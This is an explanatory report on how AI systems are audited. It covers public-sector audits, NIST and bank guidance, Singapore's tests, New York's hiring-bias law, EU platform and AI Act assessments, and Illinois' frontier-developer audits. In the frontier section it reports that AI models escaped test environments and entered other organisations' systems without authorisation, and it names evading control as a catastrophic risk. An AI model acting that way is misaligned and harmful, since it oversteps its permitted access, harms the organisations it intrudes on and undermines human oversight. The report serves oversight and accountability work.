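In a February 2024 audit, GAO checked a Department of Homeland Security tool against 11 practices from its 2021 framework. The tool looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats. The department had fully adopted four of the practices and partly adopted five. It hadn't documented where the data used to develop the tool came from, or assessed whether that data was reliable. GAO also found that one of the two uses of AI for cybersecurity that the department had listed was not AI. GAO made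 eight recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them.

An agency must tell Congress what it has done about GAO's recommendations, and Congress controls the agency's budget. This gives the agency some reason to act on them, though GAO can't force it to.

### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit produced the best-known results. According to the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, it began developing its framework when Dutch ministries were using more algorithms and a court in The Hague had ruled that SyRI, a fraud detection system, breached European law. In May 2022, the Court of Audit reported on nine algorithms, some of them quite simple, that public bodies were using. It found that three met all of its basic requirements.

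The failures varied. The police used a system to forecast where and when crimes were likely, but didn't check it for bias. The office responsible for identity documents used a supplier's software to assess the quality of passport photographs, but couldn't verify the results itself. The retailer is in much the same position with its vendor. In other cases, weak controls raised the risk of unauthorised access to a system.

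Six of the nine algorithms failed, but this doesn't show that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are defective, because the Court of Audit chose algorithms that mattered to citizens and businesses rather than drawing them at random. Even in a random sample, three passes out of nine would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Failing a basic requirement also doesn't prove that an algorithm has harmed anybody. In the police's case, it is worrying that they didn't know whether their system was biased.

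The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, partly because of a scandal over childcare benefits. In October 2024, the Court of Audit published a survey in which 70 public organisations reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of the systems were in the register, and the organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of those they were using. The organisations supplied these figures themselves, and the Court of Audit didn't check them as it had checked the nine algorithms in its earlier audit. The figures still suggest that the earlier audit hadn't led most of the government to keep basic records.

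The Court of Audit also revised its framework. Brand and colleagues describe version 2.0, from 2024, as a very detailed guide with five parts: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. They would separate bias from the rest of "model and data", and they point out that the framework doesn't cover human rights in general. Separating bias seems worth doing, because an auditor could otherwise bury a finding of bias, which matters to the people the model rejects, in a long and favourable report on the quality of the model and its data.

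### NIST's voluntary framework and US bank guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that develops measurement standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework sets out voluntary good practice for any organisation. Its four functions are Govern (assigning responsibility for risk), Map (working out what a system is for and whom it could harm), Measure (measuring the risks) and Manage (deciding what to do about them).

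Under Measure, the vendor would evaluate the fairness of its scores and document the results. NIST also wants regular assessments to involve people who didn't build the system, from either inside or outside the company. But the framework doesn't set a minimum impact ratio or a sample size, and NIST doesn't issue a rating, an opinion or a certificate to those who use it. An auditor can still draw criteria from the framework, but somebody has to supply the fairness measure and the limit.

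In July 2024, NIST added a generative AI profile to its AI Risk Management Framework, with 12 categories of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion to be removed from the framework, so an audit report based on it should name the edition. NIST's advice has no legal effect by itself, but laws can give it one. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that finds a violation through an internal review may have a defence if it substantially complies with the generative AI profile.

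US bank supervisors have moved towards more flexibility. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published joint guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. Under it, a bank that scored loan applicants would keep an inventory of its models and have each one validated. The validators would examine each model's theory and data, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what borrowers later did. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge, independence and influence to change the outcome. These critics could work for the bank as long as they had no stake in whether the model passed.

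Comparing predictions with outcomes is a technical test, and banks can run it more easily than most organizations because they find out which borrowers repay. Like the retailer, though, they can't see how the people they rejected would have behaved.

In October 2025, the OCC clarified that it didn't require community banks to validate their models every year. In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version. It excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Supervisors won't criticize a bank simply for not following the new guidance, but they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. Examiners can therefore demand a great deal of evidence about a credit model, but they have less specific guidance for generative AI and AI agents, which are the hardest systems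 to test.

### Singapore's tests and the governance generalisation

The ICO's audits deal mainly with governance and largely leave technical testing to researchers and companies, but Singapore's AI Verify includes technical tests. The government launched it in 2022 as a testing framework with free software that a company can run on its own servers. The software tests certain kinds of model for fairness, robustness and explainability. The company also answers questions about its processes and supplies supporting documents, and a report combines these answers with the test results.

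Using AI Verify is voluntary, and the company usually tests its own system. AI Verify has no pass mark, and its report doesn't guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. If the vendor ran its scoring software through AI Verify, the retailer would get some measurements that an auditor could use as evidence, but it would still need to decide how large a gap between men and women to accept.

In 2025, Singapore went further with a Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined whole applications in the settings where they were used, such as hospitals and banks, rather than just the underlying models. They found that working out what to test was often harder than running the tests, and that organisations seldom had suitable test data ready. The final output did not always show where a fault arose, so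 testers sometimes had to check intermediate steps too. They also found AI models useful for grading large numbers of answers, but only when people calibrated them carefully.

All the participants volunteered, so the pilot's results can't be used to estimate how common faults are in generative AI products. But the pilot showed that a government can organise technical tests of real applications without passing a law. Singapore followed it with a permanent testing programme in July 2025. The white paper's catalogue and the US bank guidance are also exceptions to the generalisation. It would be more accurate to say that public bodies often ask for technical tests in their guidance, but usually let the organisation or the auditor choose the measure and the limit.

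### Do regulators expect more assurance?

Across the three sources of frameworks, the main differences are these:

| | Regulators and public auditors | Academic frameworks | Industry frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Enforce or explain the law, hold government to account, or spread good practice | Expose harm or propose a better method | Manage risk and reassure boards, customers and insurers |
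| Criteria | Laws, official guidance and identified risks | Principles, laws or measures that the researchers choose | A published standard, or terms agreed with the client |
| Evidence | Mostly documents and interviews, sometimes code, data and tests | Repeatable tests, plus internal records if the company cooperates | Company records, interviews and tests of controls, sometimes technical tests |
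| Independence | Strong when a public body does the audit, weaker when a company assesses itself | Usually strong for outside researchers | Varies, and the client usually pays |
| Assurance expected | Seldom specified in AI guidance | Seldom specified | From none to reasonable assurance, as in a SOC 2 opinion |

Every column in the table has exceptions. For example, Brand and colleagues describe a paper from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, that proposes three levels of assurance, the first of which relies on documents. But the table helps test a common belief that regulators expect more assurance than academics or companies do.

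Regulators have more power than consultancies to obtain evidence. If a vendor refuses to show a consultancy an earlier version of its software, the consultancy can qualify or withdraw its conclusion. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can issue an assessment notice requiring access. A regulator's audit is therefore most valuable when the evidence exists but the company doesn't want to share it.

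Auditors with more power don't always collect more evidence. An ICO audit of three to five days could easily collect less than a SOC 2 examination that tests controls over a whole year. Regulators also have a limited remit. The ICO can ask whether the vendor processes applicants' data fairly and accurately, but its role doesn't include advising the retailer on whether the software picks good staff.

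Most of this guidance also doesn't name a level of assurance. NIST and AI Verify don't set one, and the ICO asks for "independent assurance" in its toolkit without defining how much. For government auditors, the general standards that apply to all their work partly fill this gap. The international standards for audit offices recognise both reasonable and limited assurance, and GAO's auditing standards require enough evidence to give a reasonable basis for each finding. GAO's reports on AI systems must therefore meet that standard of evidence, even though its AI framework doesn't set one. Some binding audit duties, which are separate from this guidance, do specify a level of assurance.

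There are decent reasons for guidance to leave the level of assurance open. The ICO's toolkit has to work for a hospital that diagnoses cancer and for a shop that uses AI to sort its emails, and requiring reasonable assurance from both would waste the shop's money. Brand and colleagues describe the UK government's approach as using fewer assurance techniques for low-risk systems and more for high-risk ones. But a flexible rule also gives companies a reason to choose the cheapest audit that satisfies it.

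A regulator could avoid much of this by specifying a level of assurance for particular claims rather than for whole systems. The ICO could use its new code to ask large employers for reasonable assurance that a person properly reviewed each rejection, because the logs and a random sample of cases can support a positive opinion. It might have to accept limited assurance that no group of applicants is at a disadvantage, because some groups are small and the data is often missing. It could then require the auditor to list the groups that could not be tested.

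## Audits required by law for hiring tools, online platforms and high-risk systems

Some lawmakers have made checks on AI compulsory. New York City requires employers to publish a bias calculation for certain hiring software. The European Union requires the largest online platforms to obtain an auditor's opinion every year, but it lets suppliers of most high-risk AI systems check their own products.

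| | New York City's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Employers and employment agencies that use the software | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Mainly the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name |
| Who does the checking | An auditor with no stake in the software, the employer or the vendor | An independent firm that the platform chooses and pays | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body |
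| Criteria | A formula with no pass mark | The Act's own duties, many of them broadly worded | The Act's requirements, which technical standards are meant to make specific |
| Evidence | Selection rates or scores by sex and race | Company controls, records, samples and tests | A quality management system and technical documentation, including test results |
| What the public sees | The rates and impact ratios | The audit report without confidential parts, and the platform's response | A declaration of conformity and basic details in an EU database |
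| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation, with each day of use counted separately | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | For most companies, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Local Law 144 and its 23 ratios

Suppose the retailer uses the applicant-scoring software to fill office jobs in New York City. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits this unless an independent auditor has audited the software for bias within the past year and the retailer has published a summary of the audit. The law applies if the retailer relies only on the score, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. The retailer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

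The vendor can arrange the audit, but the retailer is responsible for making sure it happened. An auditor doesn't count as independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the software, work for the retailer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The auditor has to calculate 23 impact ratios, one for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and each of the 14 combinations of the two. None concerns age or disability, so the audit would miss software that marks down older applicants or can't read the accessible application form. The ratios must come from real past decisions if there are enough of them, and the auditor may not guess anyone's sex or race. This rules out guessing from names, a practice the UK's data-protection regulator found in its audits of recruitment tools.

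If the software only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 200 of 400 men and 200 of 400 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the retailer interviews only the 80 highest scorers, 55 men and 25 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 25 ÷ 55, or about 0.45.

Pooled data can hide a gap too. Employers that use the same software may share one audit if each supplies its own data, even if they are hiring for dissimilar jobs. Suppose the retailer selected 120 of 400 men and 90 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.75, while the other employers together had 4,600 male and 4,600 female applicants and selected 30% of each group. The pooled ratio is 0.98, and the retailer may publish it.

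Cen and Alur point out that the law leaves much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and how to interpret the results. The auditor can also leave out certain periods if the summary discloses this. The retailer's auditor could drop the two months in which the vendor's March update marked down part-time work, as long as the summary explained why.

### Why there is no pass mark

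Local Law 144 does not require the retailer to change or stop using the software, whatever the ratios are. In its official FAQ, the city refers employers to existing federal, state and city discrimination laws, which determine whether a gap between groups is unlawful. The department that enforces the audit rule passes complaints of discrimination to a separate human rights commission. Publishing the audit results is meant to let applicants avoid biased tools and push employers towards fairer ones.

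There is a decent case against a pass mark. One worked example in the rules has 2,571 applicants, and the only ratio below 0.80 is 0.789, for Native American women. The software selected 7 of the 17 who applied, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90, so a fixed limit of 0.80 would have failed the software over one person. Even in US discrimination law, 0.80 is a rule of thumb that prompts further investigation and doesn't settle whether discrimination occurred.

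The auditor in that example could also have left the ratio out, because the rules allow this for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. In another of the city's examples, a group of four men is just large enough to require a ratio. Three of them scored above the median, which gave a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67. The rules don't require a confidence interval, so an applicant would see a precise figure with no warning of how unstable it is.

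### What 18 reports among 391 employers can show

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched for these reports as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer's website and job listings. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024).

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. An employer can also decide that its software falls outside the law. Suppose the retailer and a rival both buy the vendor's software. The retailer rejects anyone who scores below a cut-off, while the rival gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's rating and never lets it overrule the recruiter. Only the retailer needs an audit, but outsiders can't see how either company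 uses the score.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. Nobody knows how many employers have a duty to publish, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report. The compliance rate would be 100% if only those 14 used software covered by the law, but 10% if 140 did. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

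The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 ratios below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit, because a bad ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues calculated that a year of violations would cost at most $547,500, while a lawsuit could cost far more. The published reports also left out 20% of ratios because the groups were small, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

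The interviews and the published ratios are consistent with employers hiding bad results, but they can't prove it. The sample was also narrow. It came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates and covered only the law's first few months. A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits by November 2024, but found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

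### The State Comptroller's review

New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reviewed how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The report, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city had received two complaints, and its officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems.

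Two complaints in two years are very weak evidence that employers were complying. The city relied on applicants to report violations, and an applicant who never learns that software scored them would not know to report one. In a statement reposted by the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said that the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. Wright and colleagues had found the same weakness as outside researchers two years earlier.

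The city promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It has since enforced consumer and worker protection law in general more aggressively, which WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) attributes to a new commissioner, more money and more staff. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes no change to the hiring-software rules before July 2027. More inspectors could catch employers that plainly use covered software without an audit, but they will still struggle to challenge an employer that says its recruiters make the decisions unless they can see its records.

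### An annual opinion on the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a much broader audit. Every year, each of the largest platforms must pay an outside firm to judge whether it met its duties under the Act and kept its commitments under any codes of conduct it joined. Some duties are specific, such as telling users why the platform removed a post. Others concern "systemic risks", which include harm to children and discrimination.

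Article 37 of the Act limits who may do the audit. A firm is ineligible if it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, which is far more than a New York bias auditor can insist on.

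The law also sets the level of assurance. Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which contains the detailed rules for these audits, requires the auditor to reach each conclusion with what *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* quotes as "a reasonable level of assurance". The auditor has to plan the work around three risks, which *Addressing the regulatory gap* found in an early draft and which the final version kept:

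- Inherent risk is the risk that the platform would break a duty if it had no controls.
- Control risk is the risk that the platform's own controls fail to prevent or catch a breach.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses a breach that the controls let through.

Accountants often multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to estimate the chance of wrongly giving a clean opinion. Suppose the inherent risk is 40%, the control risk is 50%, and the auditor wants an overall risk of 5%. The detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.40 × 0.50), or 25%. If the controls are useless, the control risk is 100% and the detection risk can be at most 12.5%, so the auditor has to test more. The regulation doesn't prescribe this formula, and nobody has good figures to put in it for something like harm to teenagers, but it still helps explain why an auditor who finds weak controls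 has to change the original plan.

Article 37, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". The auditor first reaches a conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that missed one of 80 duties therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that missed all 80. Readers need the separate conclusions, which the audit report must list. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion on a duty, the report must explain why.

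When the opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to set out its response, and it must explain why it rejects any recommendation. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but the European Commission gets the full version.

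### Testing an algorithm or reading about it

Many of these duties depend on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. The platform has to explain the relevant systems to the auditor. Experiments on an algorithm count as audit tests under the regulation, but the auditor has to design them.

One duty is to offer users at least one version of the feed that isn't based on profiling them. An auditor could confirm that this option exists by reading the design documents and watching an employee switch it on. To test whether it works, the auditor could create two new accounts and use one to watch only football and the other only cookery for a week, then switch both to the unprofiled feed and compare the two feeds. If one is still full of football, the platform is probably still using the viewing history.

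*Beyond the Checkbox* (January 2026) examined four audit reports from the first round, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. It found that the auditors assessed AI systems with inconsistent methods and too little technical depth, and it recommends tests with simulated users, much like the one with the two accounts. The criticism is fair, but it is based on the public versions of four reports about social media. Platforms may have removed some of the auditors' tests from these versions as confidential, in which case the public cannot judge those tests.

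Some auditors in the first round also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. An auditor may not want to pre-empt the regulator, but these were often the duties that readers most wanted to know about.

A small number of firms did much of the auditing. The audits cited in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) and *Beyond the Checkbox* show that EY audited at least ten of the first 19 services the Commission designated, including YouTube, Google Search and Apple's App Store. Sharing an auditor should make the reports on these services easier to compare, but if EY's way of testing recommender systems has a weakness, all ten audits may share it.

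### Reasonable assurance about unreasonable vagueness

Vague duties are the hardest to audit. A platform must put in place "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the systemic risks it identifies. To judge whether measures against dangerous diet videos are effective, for example, an auditor needs to know how many such videos a 14-year-old could still see before the measures count as ineffective, and the Act doesn't give a number. The platform tells the auditor what benchmarks it uses, and the auditor can criticise them, but two equally careful auditors of similar platforms could reach opposite conclusions because the benchmarks differ.

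The requirement for reasonable assurance doesn't solve this, because more evidence won't help much if nobody has settled the criteria. An auditor may be tempted to check instead whether the platform has a process for reducing the risk, because that question has a clear answer. The auditor would then reach a process-led conclusion about a duty that concerns outcomes.

*Doing Audits Right?* suggests combining random samples of content with legal analysis. For example, an auditor could draw 1,000 posts at random and have lawyers decide which are illegal. If they find 20, the estimated share across the platform is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. Another auditor could repeat this a year later to see whether the share had fallen. The method works less well for rare but very serious content, because a sample of 1,000 may not include any. It also can't show how many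 people saw each post.

The criticisms of the audits concern the first round, which platforms published in late 2024. The audits are annual, so the same platforms should have had two more by the end of 2026, and their auditors may have improved their methods since.

A negative audit opinion doesn't lead automatically to a fine. The Commission has to investigate and prove a breach itself, though an audit report may help it decide where to look. In December 2025, after investigating X for two years, it issued its first fine under the DSA, charging the company €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

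### The provider's own assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act counts software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Before selling the scoring software in the EU, the vendor will have to carry out a conformity assessment, but it can do this without an outside auditor. The Act calls this procedure internal control, and it has three steps:

1. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
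2. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software does too.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the software, and the way it will monitor the software after sale, match the documentation.

The quality management system is a set of written policies and procedures that must cover design, testing, data management, risk, serious incidents and monitoring after sale. It must also state which managers and staff are responsible for what. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, may help the vendor prepare these documents, but doesn't prove that the vendor complies with the Act.

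The technical documentation describes what the software is for, how the vendor built it, which data it was trained on and how people can oversee it. It also contains signed and dated test reports and the metrics the vendor used to assess accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects. The vendor must keep the documentation for ten years after putting the software on the market.

If the vendor is satisfied that the system meets the requirements, it signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. It has to repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. A retailer that puts its own name on the software, or modifies it substantially, takes over the vendor's duties.

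Suppose the vendor's tests show an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. The Act requires the vendor to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce it, but sets no minimum ratio. The vendor might conclude that the gap reflects differences in relevant experience, record its reasons and sign the declaration. An applicant who looks up the software in the database will find the declaration but not the impact ratio.

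There are reasonable arguments for letting providers declare their own conformity, as the EU has long allowed makers of many ordinary products to do. Providers know their software best, and outside assessors are scarce. The declaration also makes the provider legally responsible for its claims, and national authorities can demand the documentation and fine a provider whose software doesn't comply. But an authority may not look until someone complains, and by then the software may have scored applicants for years.

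### When an outside body is needed

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires internal control, in which providers assess their own systems, for all stand-alone high-risk uses except biometrics. A vendor of hiring software therefore doesn't need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country appoints to assess conformity. Verma and colleagues overstate the role of notified bodies when they describe them as evaluating high-risk systems in employment, education and other fields.

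A provider of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can use internal control only if it has fully applied the relevant EU technical standards or an official substitute for them. Otherwise, a notified body must assess its quality management system and technical documentation. The notified body can inspect the training and test data and run its own tests if the provider's tests are inadequate. It can also ask for access to the model once other ways of checking have proved insufficient. The notified body is therefore the only assessor that could do a technical audit with white-box access under the Act's procedures for stand-alone systems.

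AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment procedure in those laws. Many medical devices already need an outside assessor, who will also have to check the AI requirements.

### New dates and unfinished standards

None of the high-risk duties applied on 2 August 2026, the original date for most of them. A few days earlier, on 27 July, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives its formal name as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The dates now in force are:

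| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, education and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before its compliance date generally has to meet the duties only if its design later changes significantly. The vendor could therefore sell the current version of its scoring software in 2027 and let retailers keep using it without a conformity assessment, as long as it made no major design changes.

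Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to give the EU's standards committee time to finish the technical standards. These should turn broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, into something a provider can check. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, but the committee still had standards to publish when the Omnibus took effect.

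The Commission wanted to link the deadlines to the standards being ready. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which apply whether or not the standards exist, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. If the standards are late, a face-recognition company would have to go to a notified body, so its system would get more outside scrutiny. The hiring vendor would still assess itself, but it would have to interpret the requirements alone.

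Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Omnibus gives companies more freedom to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The vendor might then be able to check whether its two-year definition of a good hire disadvantages people with long-term illnesses, if it can get reliable health data and protect it properly.

### A number, an opinion and a declaration

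Only the DSA audit is a full assurance engagement as accountants define the term. A New York bias audit is closer to an agreed-upon procedures engagement, because the auditor can run the required calculation and report the numbers without concluding whether they are acceptable. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, the vendor is both the responsible party and the assessor, so its declaration gives outsiders no independent assurance.

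Some people would find other approaches more useful than the DSA's. A rejected applicant's lawyer would get more from a published impact ratio of 0.75 than from a "positive with comments" opinion on a platform's measures against discrimination. The lawyer could compare the ratio with those of other employers and ask the retailer to explain it. A regulator investigating why the software favours men would probably prefer the technical documentation required by the AI Act, which should show how the vendor chose its training data and what it knew about the gap.

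Each law would need a different fix. New York could require every employer that hires in the city to state whether it uses covered software. Failing to provide the statement would then be a violation, and an employer that wrongly claimed to be exempt would have done so in writing. This would cost most employers very little. The retailer could still publish a poor ratio and keep using the software, so the city would also have to decide how to respond to poor results, perhaps by investigating further whenever the data show a gap too large to be due to chance.

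Under the DSA, the Commission could make platforms commit to measurable benchmarks before the audit starts and publish them with the report. Platforms would have an incentive to choose easy benchmarks, but outsiders could see how easy they were. Under the AI Act, the EU could require vendors of hiring tools to publish their test results for each group. Vendors might then test less, as employers in New York who didn't post audits may have done, so the rule would also have to specify which tests to run.

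When a vendor sells in both New York and the European Union, a European authority can make use of the audit results published in New York. If a New York employer has published an impact ratio of 0.75 for the vendor's scoring software, the authority can ask the vendor for its technical documentation and check how it dealt with the same gap. A vendor that had never looked into the gap would find it hard to defend its declaration of conformity.

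## Audits of the companies that build the most capable models

The vendor of the applicant-scoring software may rent the underlying model from a frontier developer such as OpenAI. The laws on hiring tools and online platforms apply to products that somebody sells or uses. A frontier developer can create serious risks before it has a product to sell, so the newest audit schemes examine the company as well as its models.

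### Risks that begin before release

An auditor who tests only the released product learns very little about how the developer used the model before release, protected it from theft and decided to release it. Suppose the developer finishes training a model in March and starts selling access to it in September. Between those dates, its own engineers may use the model to write code and run experiments, which can give it access to the company's computers. Somebody could steal the model's weights and run a copy without the safeguards that the developer builds into the public version. Managers also have to decide whether to release the model, perhaps in the same week that a competitor launches a better one.

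Several developers have already had incidents of this kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. An auditor of the public products would have had no particular reason to examine those test environments.

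Auditing a whole company also means finding out which models it has. The company can supply a list, but it might leave out a risky internal model. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so the auditor could compare the list with the company's computing records, much as the retailer's auditor compared the AI register with purchase records. The company would have to explain any large training run that didn't match a model on the list.

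### What Illinois requires

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that meets these criteria later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

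The framework sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover internal use of models, the security of unreleased weights and pre-release reviews. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

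The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. That assessment includes whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. The Act settles some of the other terms of the audit and leaves others open:

| | What the Act provides | What it leaves open |
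|---|---|---|
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published | Whether the auditor may query the models or interview staff |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result | Whether the auditor may also sell the company advice, and how many years in a row it may serve |
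| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of hiring people with expertise in frontier model safety | Who checks that the auditor is competent |
| Report | Findings, methods, the information reviewed, conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature | The level of assurance |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days after the company receives the report | When the auditor must finish the report |

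"Substantially complied" leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement. Suppose the framework requires staff to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before more than 100 employees can use it. The auditor finds five new models in the computing records. Staff tested four in time, but 600 employees used the fifth for three weeks before anybody tested it. If the fifth was the company's most capable model, it most needed the test, and a careful auditor would report a material deviation. The Act doesn't set a figure for substantial compliance, so a more lenient auditor could look at the same dates and decide that four out of five was enough.

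The access rule is strong as written, but it refers to "materials". An auditor could argue that checking a test result requires running the model again, and a company that preferred a document review could argue that it doesn't. The company may also make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are understandable for information that could help someone steal a model, but they make the auditor's work harder to check later.

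The audit also covers only one section of the Act, and the duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours is in another. An auditor could therefore find substantial compliance at a company that had failed to report an incident, unless the failure also broke a commitment in the company's framework.

### Redactions and fines

Before publishing the auditor's report, the company may redact it as needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The legislators may have expected the state to obtain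 some full reports anyway, since the Act exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from freedom of information requests.

This is a weaker arrangement than the EU's for online platforms, where the European Commission gets the confidential parts of every audit report. Companies have a decent reason not to publish their security weaknesses, but that reason applies much less to a copy sent only to the Attorney General. If the auditor found that 600 employees had used an untested model, the company might redact the passage as sensitive security information. The Attorney General would then have to decide whether to challenge the redaction without knowing what had been removed.

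Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit giving moderate assurance would cost a frontier developer $1 million or more, so the first fine for skipping an audit might be less than the cost of the audit. A large developer would probably worry more about publicity, and about an auditor's report that a customer or court could later quote.

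### When the company writes its own criteria

The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise on most of them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), an article that supports the Act, criticizes several developers' existing frameworks for commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A company can't fail an audit of that sentence, because it complies whether or not it consults anyone. A competitor that promised to consult two outside biologists before every release could easily fail, so the audit gives companies a reason to promise less.

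Some parts of the Act discourage weak or vague commitments. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it weakens a commitment. They can also compare different companies' frameworks. The auditor could list every commitment that was too vague to test. Accountants already have grounds for doing this because their standards require suitable criteria. Such a list would embarrass a company whose framework was full of terms like "may" and "where appropriate".

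A precise framework can still be a bad one. For example, it might let the company release a model that has failed a safety test as long as a vice-president signs a waiver. An auditor who found the signature would be correct to report full compliance, but that wouldn't show that the release was safe.

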